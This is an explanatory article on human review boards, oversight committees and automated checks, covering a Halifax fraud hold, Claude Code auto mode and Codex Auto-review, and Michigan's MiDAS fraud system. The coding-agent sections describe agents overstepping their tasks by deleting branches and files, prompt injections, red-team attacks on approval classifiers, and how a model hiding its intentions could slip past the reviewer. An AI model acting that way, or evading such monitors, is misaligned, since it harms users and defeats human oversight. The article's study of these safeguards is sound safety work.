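# Human review boards and automated oversight of AI systems: where each works and where each fails

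## Review boards, oversight committees and machine checks

Software now decides, or helps to decide, who gets a loan, which posts stay online, which medical claims an insurer pays and which commands run on a computer. Organisations check such decisions in three main ways. A human review board is a group of people who decide individual cases, often on appeal, under written rules. An oversight committee is a standing body that approves, delays or refuses a whole system, release or use, not individual cases. An automated reviewer is software, often itself an AI model, that evaluates another system's action and allows, blocks or escalates it. Escalating a case means passing it to a slower, more careful or more senior reviewer once it meets a set condition.

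Most large organisations combine these forms. A bank's decision to hold a payment for suspected fraud involves all of them and shows how they differ.

### One held payment

On 28 August 2025 a customer of the British bank Halifax tried to pay more than £8,000 for a family holiday, and the bank blocked the payment. The customer rang Halifax within about nine minutes and answered the security team's questions. The bank lifted the block about 14 minutes after the call, but by then the booking was no longer available, and a new one cost £997.71 more. These facts come from *DRN-6033447*, a ruling by the Financial Ombudsman Service, the UK body that settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

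An automated reviewer placed the block, which took effect at once on one payment, before anybody at the bank had spoken to Mr M. Halifax grades its blocks. For some, the customer can confirm the payment by answering an automated call or text message; for "higher" ones, the customer has to contact the bank. The online bank Monzo has a similar escalation process. When its system stopped a £2,900 payment in November 2025, the first agent to answer the customer could not release it, but a specialist team did so within 40 minutes, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6029466*.

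A review board considers the same payment when the customer complains about it. Halifax rejected Mr M's complaint on 7 October. An investigator at the ombudsman service then sided with the bank, and when Mr M pressed on, so did an ombudsman, Amanda Scott. The service does the job of a review board, though one person decides at each stage instead of a panel. Scott considered whether Halifax had treated Mr M fairly during these 23 minutes. She found no undue delay and reasoned that a call from the bank would have taken about as long as the call to the bank. She might have been more inclined to agree with Mr M if he had learned of the block much later. She would not tell Halifax how to run its security checks because she thought that was a matter for the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

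An oversight committee deals with the filter itself, so it would probably never hear of Mr M. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, wants each bank to keep an inventory of its models, with their purposes and known limits, and to rank them by risk. Under the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks*, committees, individuals or both approve models, and the bank needs procedures for restricting or prohibiting a model's use. At Lloyds Banking Group, which owns Halifax, the model risk office has ultimate responsibility for the roll-out of AI systems, according to *Lloyds draws a (second) line on AI risk*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. Such a body could ask how many genuine holidaymakers the filter stops in a month, which is outside the ombudsman's remit.

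### Where the three forms come from

Review boards in technical fields are modeled on the research-ethics board. In 1966 the US Public Health Service began to require that a committee at the researcher's own institution review any study on people before the agency paid for it. Six years later the press exposed the agency's own study at Tuskegee, Alabama, in which doctors had left some 400 Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Congress wrote ethics boards into law in 1974. The boards review one study plan at a time, before the research begins, whereas an ombudsman reviews events afterward. An American ethics board must have at least one member from outside the institution.

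The practice of approving whole systems developed around machines whose failure could hurt people who had no say in running them. In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee, under the physicist Edward Teller, to advise it on the safety of proposed reactors. Banks later adopted the practice for mathematical models. US regulators issued guidance on model risk in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance centres on "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to bring about changes. Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, sound practice is to limit the model's use or watch it more closely. The guidance is not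 binding, and under its terms banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it.

A committee's reach also depends on what counts as a model. The American guidance excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. A rule such as "hold any first payment above £5,000" could therefore fall outside the guidance while a statistical fraud score that does the same job falls inside it. The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks of several steps. The PRA takes a broader view and asks banks to consider treating complex rules as models if they materially affect business decisions. Its *SS1/23* (2023), the official summary of its principles, covers models "regardless of technology", including those bought from vendors.

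Machine checks began as alarms with a single condition, such as the whistle on some nineteenth-century boilers that sounded when the water ran low. Fraud filters apply many conditions at once. In the early 1990s the American firm HNC Software began selling card issuers a neural network called Falcon, which scored each transaction by how likely it was to be fraud. Scoring is still the usual method, and someone still has to choose the score at which the software acts.

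### In, on and over the loop

A person's role relative to the software matters as much as which form of check an organisation picks. A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect, so a bank that worked this way throughout would send no payment until an employee had cleared it. A human on the loop watches the system run and can intervene. Payments go out automatically while an analyst follows the alerts and stops any payment that looks wrong. A human over the loop sets the rules and reviews totals, for example by picking the score that triggers a hold and then studying the month's losses and complaints. Halifax mixed these roles. Its software blocked Mr M's payment without human approval, and a person was in the loop only for the release.

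Researchers define oversight differently. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call it real-time oversight when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, and systemic oversight when a developer watches results across many patients and retrains the system. Their systemic oversight is close to a human over the loop. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) instead distinguish control, which acts before or during operation to prevent a failure, from oversight, which works through governance or after the fact. By that usage, the fraud filter is control and the ombudsman is oversight. They add that oversight can prevent harm only through some control, so a committee's refusal does little unless someone can switch the model off.

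Speed rules out some of these positions. The electronics that meter fuel into a car engine work too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers build the limits in. According to Manheim and Homewood, supervision requires that the time until harm be longer than the time a person needs to understand and react. Payments are a borderline case. A transfer can complete in seconds, but a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent one, and it can also hold the money to give itself more time. Since October 2024, UK law has let banks delay an outgoing payment by up to four business days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the payer. According to the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), such grounds need an objective factual basis, so an unusual payment alone is only a reason to make inquiries.

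Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that anyone exercises judgement. Manheim and Homewood warn that some systems include a human only as a formality and are not designed to respect that person's decision. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control, in which the overseer has the responsibility but lacks the power to prevent harm. The legal researcher Johann Laux said on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. If the human is ineffective, that trust is misplaced.

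### Misses, false alarms and tired reviewers

Any reviewer, human or machine, can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases, such as Mr M's payment, that it blocks or flags.

In this invented example, a bank handles 10,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent. Its software scores each payment from 0 to 100 for suspicion and holds those that score above a threshold. The table gives the results for three thresholds.

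| Hold if score is above | Frauds held | Frauds let through | Genuine payments held | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 60% | 0.2% |
| 70 | 70 | 30 | 99 | 30% | 1% |
| 50 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 10% | 5% |

The scores of fraudulent and genuine payments overlap, since a holiday booked in a hurry can look a lot like a scam. Lowering the threshold for flagging payments catches more fraud but also flags more genuine payments, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the bank needs better information, which is why it phones the customer.

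Calls take time, however. If each release took 14 minutes, as Mr M's did, the strictest setting would require 585 calls and about 136 hours, compared with 14 hours for the loosest. Calls also fail to stop some fraud. Firms told the FCA that some victims trust the fraudster so much that they may send a payment through another bank if the first refuses it.

At the strictest setting in the table, about 85 of every 100 held payments the person answering the phone would handle are genuine. The false-alarm rate is only 5%, but genuine payments outnumber frauds by 99 to 1. An employee who has released twenty in a row has good reason to expect the next to be genuine too. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with answering many similar approval requests. Because of it, a bank that lowers the software's miss rate can raise its employees' miss rate by sending them too many payments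 to check.

Automation bias is a different weakness, and it can affect even a well-rested reviewer on the first case of the day. It is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. Psychologists who studied cockpit automation in the 1990s found two forms. Crews overlooked a problem because the system had raised no alert, or they followed an instruction from the system that their other instruments contradicted. At a bank, a cashier might make the first error by approving a frightened customer's transfer because the screen shows no warning. An analyst might make the second by continuing to refuse a payment after the customer has explained it convincingly. Telling staff to be vigilant does little to prevent either error. The policy scholar Ben Green has argued for shifting the burden from individual overseers to the institutions that deploy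 the software.

Miss and false-alarm rates are harder to measure in practice than the table suggests. A bank learns of a false alarm when the customer rings, but it learns of a miss only when a victim notices and reports it. Appeals are of limited help. The ombudsman found against Monzo in 34% of 3,372 fraud cases in one year, Eastern Eye reported, with NatWest at 33% and HSBC at 32%. Those cases are mainly about refunds after the money had gone, and they include only customers who kept complaining, so they don't measure either rate for any bank's filter.

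### Records that show tampering

Checking a decision later requires an audit trail, a time-ordered record of actions and decisions that others can use to reconstruct what happened. The record is useful only if nobody has secretly altered it, and two cryptographic tools help to show that. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length; SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A digital signature is a code computed from the hash and the signer's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that data.

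A bank can digitally sign its record of a held payment, including the time of the block, the score and the name of the employee who released it. If someone later changes the time to release from 45 minutes to 20, the record no longer matches the signed hash, so the signature check fails. But a signature does not prove that the record was true when the bank signed it. The bank also holds the key, so it could later sign a false version and destroy the original. Hash chains, which tie each record to the one before it, make such a replacement harder to hide. Similar signatures can protect provenance, the record of where a file, output or action came from and what was done to it.

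### Four questions

Checks as different as a fraud score and a committee are easier to compare on the same four points: how fast each acts, who is accountable for the result, whether an outsider can verify it, and how each fails.

The Halifax software acted at once, and the security team acted within half an hour. Mr M had until 23 February 2026, almost six months after the payment, to accept or reject the ombudsman's decision. A committee works before the first payment and at intervals afterwards, so it has time to think but cannot rescue a particular booking.

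Accountability covers who has to explain the result and who bears the loss. The PRA wants a named senior manager to answer for a bank's whole framework for managing models. This partly protects against what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest employee absorbs the blame for a fault in the system. It did not help Mr M, who paid the £997.71 himself. Even a bank that uses the four-day delay owes the customer only the interest and charges that result directly from it. The FCA excludes wider losses, such as a missed investment, and a more expensive holiday seems to be one.

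Auditability is the ability of outsiders to check a system. Monzo told its customer only that its system had flagged the payment as risky. The Financial Ombudsman Service accepted this because publishing the risk factors would help fraudsters. That is a fair argument, but it leaves the customer unable to tell a sound rule from a bad one. A regulator or independent auditor with access has to check on the customer's behalf, and needs figures as well as rules. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a rough measure when nothing better exists. If a filter scores 95% of payments, catches 70% of the frauds among them, and the bank saves the money in 80% of those, the system prevents about 53% of frauds, well below any of the three individual rates.

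Each form of oversight fails differently. Software repeats the same mistake on every payment that fits its pattern, faster than any complaints desk can respond. A review board can be right about every case it hears and still miss the people who never complain. A committee may approve a filter that works well at the time of the vote but misses more fraud as fraudsters change their methods, and there is then no single decision for anyone to appeal.

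## Approving a coding agent's actions: Claude Code and Codex

A coding agent is an AI model that works through a software task by itself, reading files, editing them and running commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. One wrong command can delete a database or publish a password, and the finished code may show no trace of it. Both companies therefore started by requiring human approval for risky steps. The program pauses and displays an approval prompt, which describes the proposed action and lets the user allow or refuse it. Under Claude Code's original settings, every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) produced a prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026).

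Halifax's software could stop a payment on its own, and a person handled the release. A coding agent instead proposes actions, and a person has to stop the bad ones, reviewing dozens or hundreds of proposals a day, usually in the middle of other work.

### How users answer the prompts

Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone proves little, since most commands are routine and even an attentive user would approve most of them. Anthropic compares it with the plans Claude Code can draw up before it changes anything, 39% of which users reject. So users do push back when they have something to think about. But a plan is a page of ordinary language that a developer can turn down for being clumsy, while a single command gives little reason to object unless it is dangerous. The gap suggests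 that users are inattentive to commands, but it doesn't show how many of their approvals were mistakes.

Many users try to avoid the prompts. By June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. About 62% had at some point switched the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command that began with "python".

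Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about how closely they read the code an agent writes and how closely they look at the actions it requests. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%), even after the researchers allowed for how often and how long each person had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems reported approving actions less carefully than others for six of the seven types.

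The percentages are rough because they come from volunteers describing their own behaviour. Designers can still use the finding that developers who habitually inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes to a file) were less likely to approve dangerous commands unread. A diff gives the reviewer something concrete to check, which a bare command often does not.

Reviewers who check an agent's work can still miss defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success at finding defects varied widely from task to task, while their confidence stayed the same. Approval fatigue, in which developers stop checking, does not explain these failures, because the participants did check but were satisfied too early.

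### Auto mode, step by step

Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to a second AI model. The company launched this "auto mode" for business teams in March 2026 and made it the starting mode on three of its plans in August. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to a third-party manual, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

A case from the company's log of real mistakes, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, shows what the system is for. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the developer's machine and some on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the ones on the server, picked those whose names fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them. With auto mode on, each action in such a session goes through a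 fixed sequence, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out:

1. The user's own rules apply first. A rule can block an action, allow it or force a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest "allow" rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let almost everything skip the later steps.
2. Tools that only read or search go ahead, and so do edits to files inside the project folder. Version-control software keeps the earlier versions, so the developer can look over those edits afterwards and undo them. A few protected files, including Claude Code's own configuration, do not get this exemption.
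3. Everything else, including the deletion, goes to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block". It first gives a single yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. Whatever passes this fast filter runs at once.
4. If the filter flags the action, the classifier takes the same material again and reasons through it in writing before it gives a verdict. The branch deletion fails here: the request was vague, nobody could reverse the command, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.
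5. The agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the prompts to the user return.

In step 5, a person is asked to decide after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total during the session. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action that triggered the prompt. If nobody is there to ask, as in a scripted overnight run, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

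The classifier works from less information than a human reviewer would have. It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code withholds both what the agent has written about those actions and the actions' results, such as the contents of a web page or file the agent has read.

Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the classifier because it may contain a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user has already agreed to a deletion, which a reviewer might accept. It withholds the contents of files and web pages because they may contain prompt injections, instructions that an outsider has planted to hijack the agent, and a classifier cannot obey text it never receives. When Anthropic added the agent's prose and tool results in tests, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. Withholding the user's messages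 along with the prose and tool results produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier loses evidence of where the agent got its information. If an agent tries to cancel job number 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Later versions partly fill this gap with checks run by Claude Code itself, the program surrounding the agent, so the agent cannot distort the results. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private.

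### What the second check buys and costs

Anthropic's engineers tested the fast filter alone and then both checks together. They counted false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. They counted misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it should not go.

| | False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses, 52 real cases | Misses, 1,000 artificial cases |
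|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second, slower check cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 actions, but its design means that it also lets more harm through. It reviews only the actions that the filter has flagged, so it can't catch a dangerous action that the filter passed, and it adds a miss whenever it wrongly releases one that the filter caught.

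Whether fewer false alarms justify more misses depends on how much false alarms disrupt users. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent would run into a wrong refusal about every 12 harmless actions, and users would go back to switching the checks off. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach the limit of 20 blocks. The setup with the 0.4% rate missed about nine of the 52 real cases, compared with three or four for the filter alone. The sample is small, so nine misses are statistically compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

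In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to shared code, and the classifier treats this as permission to overwrite the shared project's history. It may also treat approval of a similar action an hour earlier as permission for the new one. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

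An outside team, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not, and judged each of the 253 resulting actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones, partly because more than a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which step 2 allows without any check. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones, and its false-alarm rate was 31.9%. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately collected ambiguous requests, which are less common in everyday work. The same reviewer is considerably more reliable when the user has been specific.

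### Codex puts a fence first

OpenAI's design relies less on the reviewer. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit those in chosen folders and run local commands without approval, but has no network access. Until April 2026, Codex had to ask the user before acting outside the sandbox, unless the user had given it full access. Auto-review, released that month, sends these requests to a second Codex agent whose only job is to approve or deny them.

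Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with an internal OpenAI snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The drop from 720 interruptions to three is consistent with OpenAI's estimate that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often, though the ratios vary with the work and with how restrictive the sandbox is.

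OpenAI also made the opposite choice about evidence. According to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the results of earlier actions and the messages that the agent has shown the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing. Such a reviewer could find out where job number 123 came from, but it also reads text that a stranger may have written.

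After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result another way. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. A user who disagrees can approve a denied action for one more attempt, but the automated reviewer checks it again and can still refuse if the policy does not let users overrule that kind of denial.

Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it receives, more than the 97% that looks like carelessness in Claude Code's users. Attentive and inattentive reviewers both approve nearly everything when nearly everything is harmless, so an approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is paying attention. Testing that requires planting actions the reviewer should refuse. Auto-review denied 90.3% of OpenAI's artificial examples of an agent overstepping its task. Anthropic gave the same kind of test to people.

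### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic worked through a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. They used Claude Code in a purpose-built environment and answered its permission prompts. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing harmful ran. Anthropic then tested auto mode on the same commands.

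The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reported that in 800 cases only auto mode blocked the command, and in six only the testers did. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
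| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Many organisations would be inclined to use both reviewers and refuse an action if either objects. That rule would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%. Adding the person's vote raises the catch rate by about half a percentage point, but requires somebody to answer every prompt in every session.

The gain is small partly because the testers caught so little and partly because they tended to miss the same commands as auto mode. They blocked 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If the two sets of errors had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of auto mode's 116 misses instead of six. This suggests that some commands are harder than others for both software and people to recognize as dangerous.

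The table is also evidence against a popular arrangement in which the machine flags commands and a person makes the final decision. If the testers had reviewed the 937 flagged commands as attentively as they did in the study, they would have kept 137 blocked and let 800 run. People would probably look harder at a rare warning than at the fortieth routine prompt, but Anthropic's study did not test that, and any such arrangement depends on it.

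Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session. They blocked about 17% of those that arrived early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the start.

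### How far the result carries

Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product and published it in the article that announced auto mode as the default. An outside vendor collected the answers, and the testers did not know which behaviour was under study. This protects against some kinds of bias, but not against bias in the choice of commands. A classifier should do best on "clearly dangerous" commands. It missed 11% of them here, but 17% of the 52 real cases, where the danger lay in going slightly beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic also reported only misses from the study, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

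The testers were also not protecting anything of their own. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a command and is more likely to know what it would destroy. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Nobody has measured the size of these effects, but one would have to be very large to close a gap between 13.6% and 89.0%. In the ordinary case, where a person answers routine prompts for an hour or two, the ranking of the two reviewers is probably reliable, but the exact figures are not.

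The study does not cover the unusual case of an engineer who is approving a single change to a live system, knows what the change is for and has time to check it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its engineers had written in the spring that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully.

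Other evidence in the August announcement agrees with the study but has its own weaknesses. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own mode, and anyone who followed the company's advice would have used manual approval for the riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

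Two outside firms tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that had worked, and the miss rate across the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic had no access to, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review, a product that OpenAI has since updated. Auto mode's reviewer contributed only a little to Claude's result, because the attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average even with every check turned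 off.

### What a model cannot judge from the text of a command

Both companies tell users not to treat their reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving a command. They add that it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model might make requests that look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. In artificial test cases, Auto-review denied 99.3% of the prompt injections that tried to run outside code or to steal or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI's researchers included deletions and tampering, although they considered many of the additional misses too minor to matter.

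A more basic problem affects any reviewer, human or machine, who has only the wording of a command to go on. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, because its effect depends on other files that it runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shall We Approve?* with 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless twin that had the same request and command and differed only in the code the command would run. A model that read the whole conversation but had no information about the command's effects could not reliably tell the twins apart, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones.

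The researchers then let the command run first in a sealed copy of the project, with the network cut off, and gave the same model a short report of what had changed. With this information, the model made fewer errors of both kinds, blocking the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the twins. If the model refuses a command, the system discards the copy and the real project is untouched. The trial run added about half a second to each command that the model allowed. The method works only while the copy stays sealed off, because nobody can take back a message once it has left the machine.

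On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, Wu and colleagues found harm in 19.7% of tasks with no approval, 14.8% with Claude Code's auto mode and 6.7% with their own system. They ran auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so the 14.8% is better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic sells. It is a modest improvement over no approval, and far from the 89% in the testers' study, where the danger was visible in the command's text.

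The frontier models behind coding agents are also becoming harder to monitor, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests such models before release (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

### Who answers for an approved action

Having no review is still the worst option. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most often the user had given Codex full access with the sandbox and Auto-review both off, according to a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux reposted on Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026).

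Claude Code explicitly assigns blame in that situation. The first time someone starts it with all checks off, they see a warning and must accept responsibility for whatever follows. Auto mode has a milder notice that it does not guarantee safety. In both cases the user bears the loss first, and under auto mode the user may never have seen the command. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site (Vorwerck, 2026), Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, says, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Kunsman uses auto mode for most work but verifies each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen, the platform manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, set auto mode never to approve messages to other people.

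Those engineers choose what to review based on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. This uses a tired reviewer's attention better than the original prompts did, but the engineer must still recognise in advance which session is dangerous.

Outsiders can check the approval rules more easily than individual decisions. OpenAI publishes Auto-review's policy with the Codex source code, and a Claude Code user can print the full list of what auto mode blocks and allows by default. But only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues kept logs of their agents' actions or audited them. And since a summer update, Claude Code has explained refusals in most sessions only with the fixed phrase "Blocked by classifier".

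## Unemployment fraud findings in Michigan: decisions with no reviewer

Unlike Claude Code and Codex, which hand at least some decisions back to a person, the system run by Michigan's unemployment agency usually didn't. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it accused tens of thousands of people of benefit fraud, fined them and collected the money from their pay and tax refunds. The agency later acknowledged that most of these cases had no human review at any stage, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020).

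The software was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had reason to want it because unemployment had peaked at 15.3% in the recession, the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor had found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024). A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, helped write the request for bids, which called for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". FAST Enterprises built the system.

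### How a mismatch became a debt

MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed if-then rules that the agency supplied and FAST coded. It was not a learning system. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, who heard one of the lawsuits, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". His December 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes the process in detail.

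The process began by comparing employers' quarterly wage reports with the weekly answers claimants gave the agency. According to the complaint, as summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), MiDAS did this by "income spreading", which meant averaging a quarter's pay over all its weeks. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job and truthfully reports no income for the other eight. Averaging assigns them $500 for each of the 13 weeks, which makes the eight truthful reports look false.

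In Khadija Cole's case, for example, the agency's notice listed earnings of exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks in 2014. It demanded that she repay $362 for each week, or $4,706 in total, plus a penalty of four times that, $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during bankruptcy, so hers is not a clear case of an innocent claimant. But Lawson found evidence that income spreading had produced the accusation.

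When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. Certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant also indicated that any error was unintentional. Not answering led to the same finding. MiDAS could not determine a claimant's intent.

MiDAS usually issued its findings at night. Claimants then received two notices, with the same title and form number but different contents, and a bill for the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. They had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment, then had their state and federal tax refunds diverted to the agency. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages.

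### Silence as an admission

An agency has to be able to close a case when a claimant doesn't reply, or a fraudster could escape by ignoring the mail. It can decide on the evidence already in the file, which in Michigan might have justified a finding that someone had been overpaid. But the logic trees also inferred from an unreturned form that the claimant had intended to commit fraud.

People had many innocent reasons not to reply. MiDAS searched up to six years of old claims, so its questionnaires often went to people who no longer drew benefits and had stopped opening their online accounts. Others had moved. The agency's notice to Michelle Davison came back undeliverable in November 2014. Davison gave the agency a new address by phone that December, but it never sent the questionnaire again, and in January it issued another fraud finding. Davison learned of the debt when the tax authorities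 diverted a refund. The appeal was late, but Davison won in May 2017.

One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, admitted deleting the agency's emails and leaving its letters unread. Such carelessness is weak evidence of fraud, but it led to a $28,380 penalty on top of a $7,095 overpayment.

The agency had also made people less likely to respond to its questionnaire. The new version no longer gave the facts behind the suspicion or warned that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding. CSG had recommended clearer wording and an examiner's review of each decision the software proposed, but the agency did not adopt the review for these cases. The review would still have favored the software's decisions, because an examiner who disagreed with one would have needed a manager's approval. CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed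 too harsh.

### Grant Bauserman's tax refund

Answering on time did not always help. Grant Bauserman collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014 after leaving a job at Eaton Aeroquip. The dates below come from the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The last column marks where a person could have intervened.

| Date | What happened | Who could have stopped it |
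|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2014 | The agency issues two notices: Bauserman was ineligible, and had deliberately misled it. It demands $19,910. | An examiner who first asked Bauserman and the employer about the weeks in question |
| Within the appeal period | Bauserman protests on the agency's website, and the case goes to the state's hearings office. | A judge, by hearing it |
| Before June 2015 | The hearings office sends the case back to the agency. | Any employee who read what Bauserman had submitted |
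| 16 June 2015 | The agency takes Bauserman's tax refund. | Anyone who checked for an unresolved protest before collecting |
| 30 September 2015 | After reviewing Bauserman's information, the agency declares its findings "null and void". It later returns the money. | |

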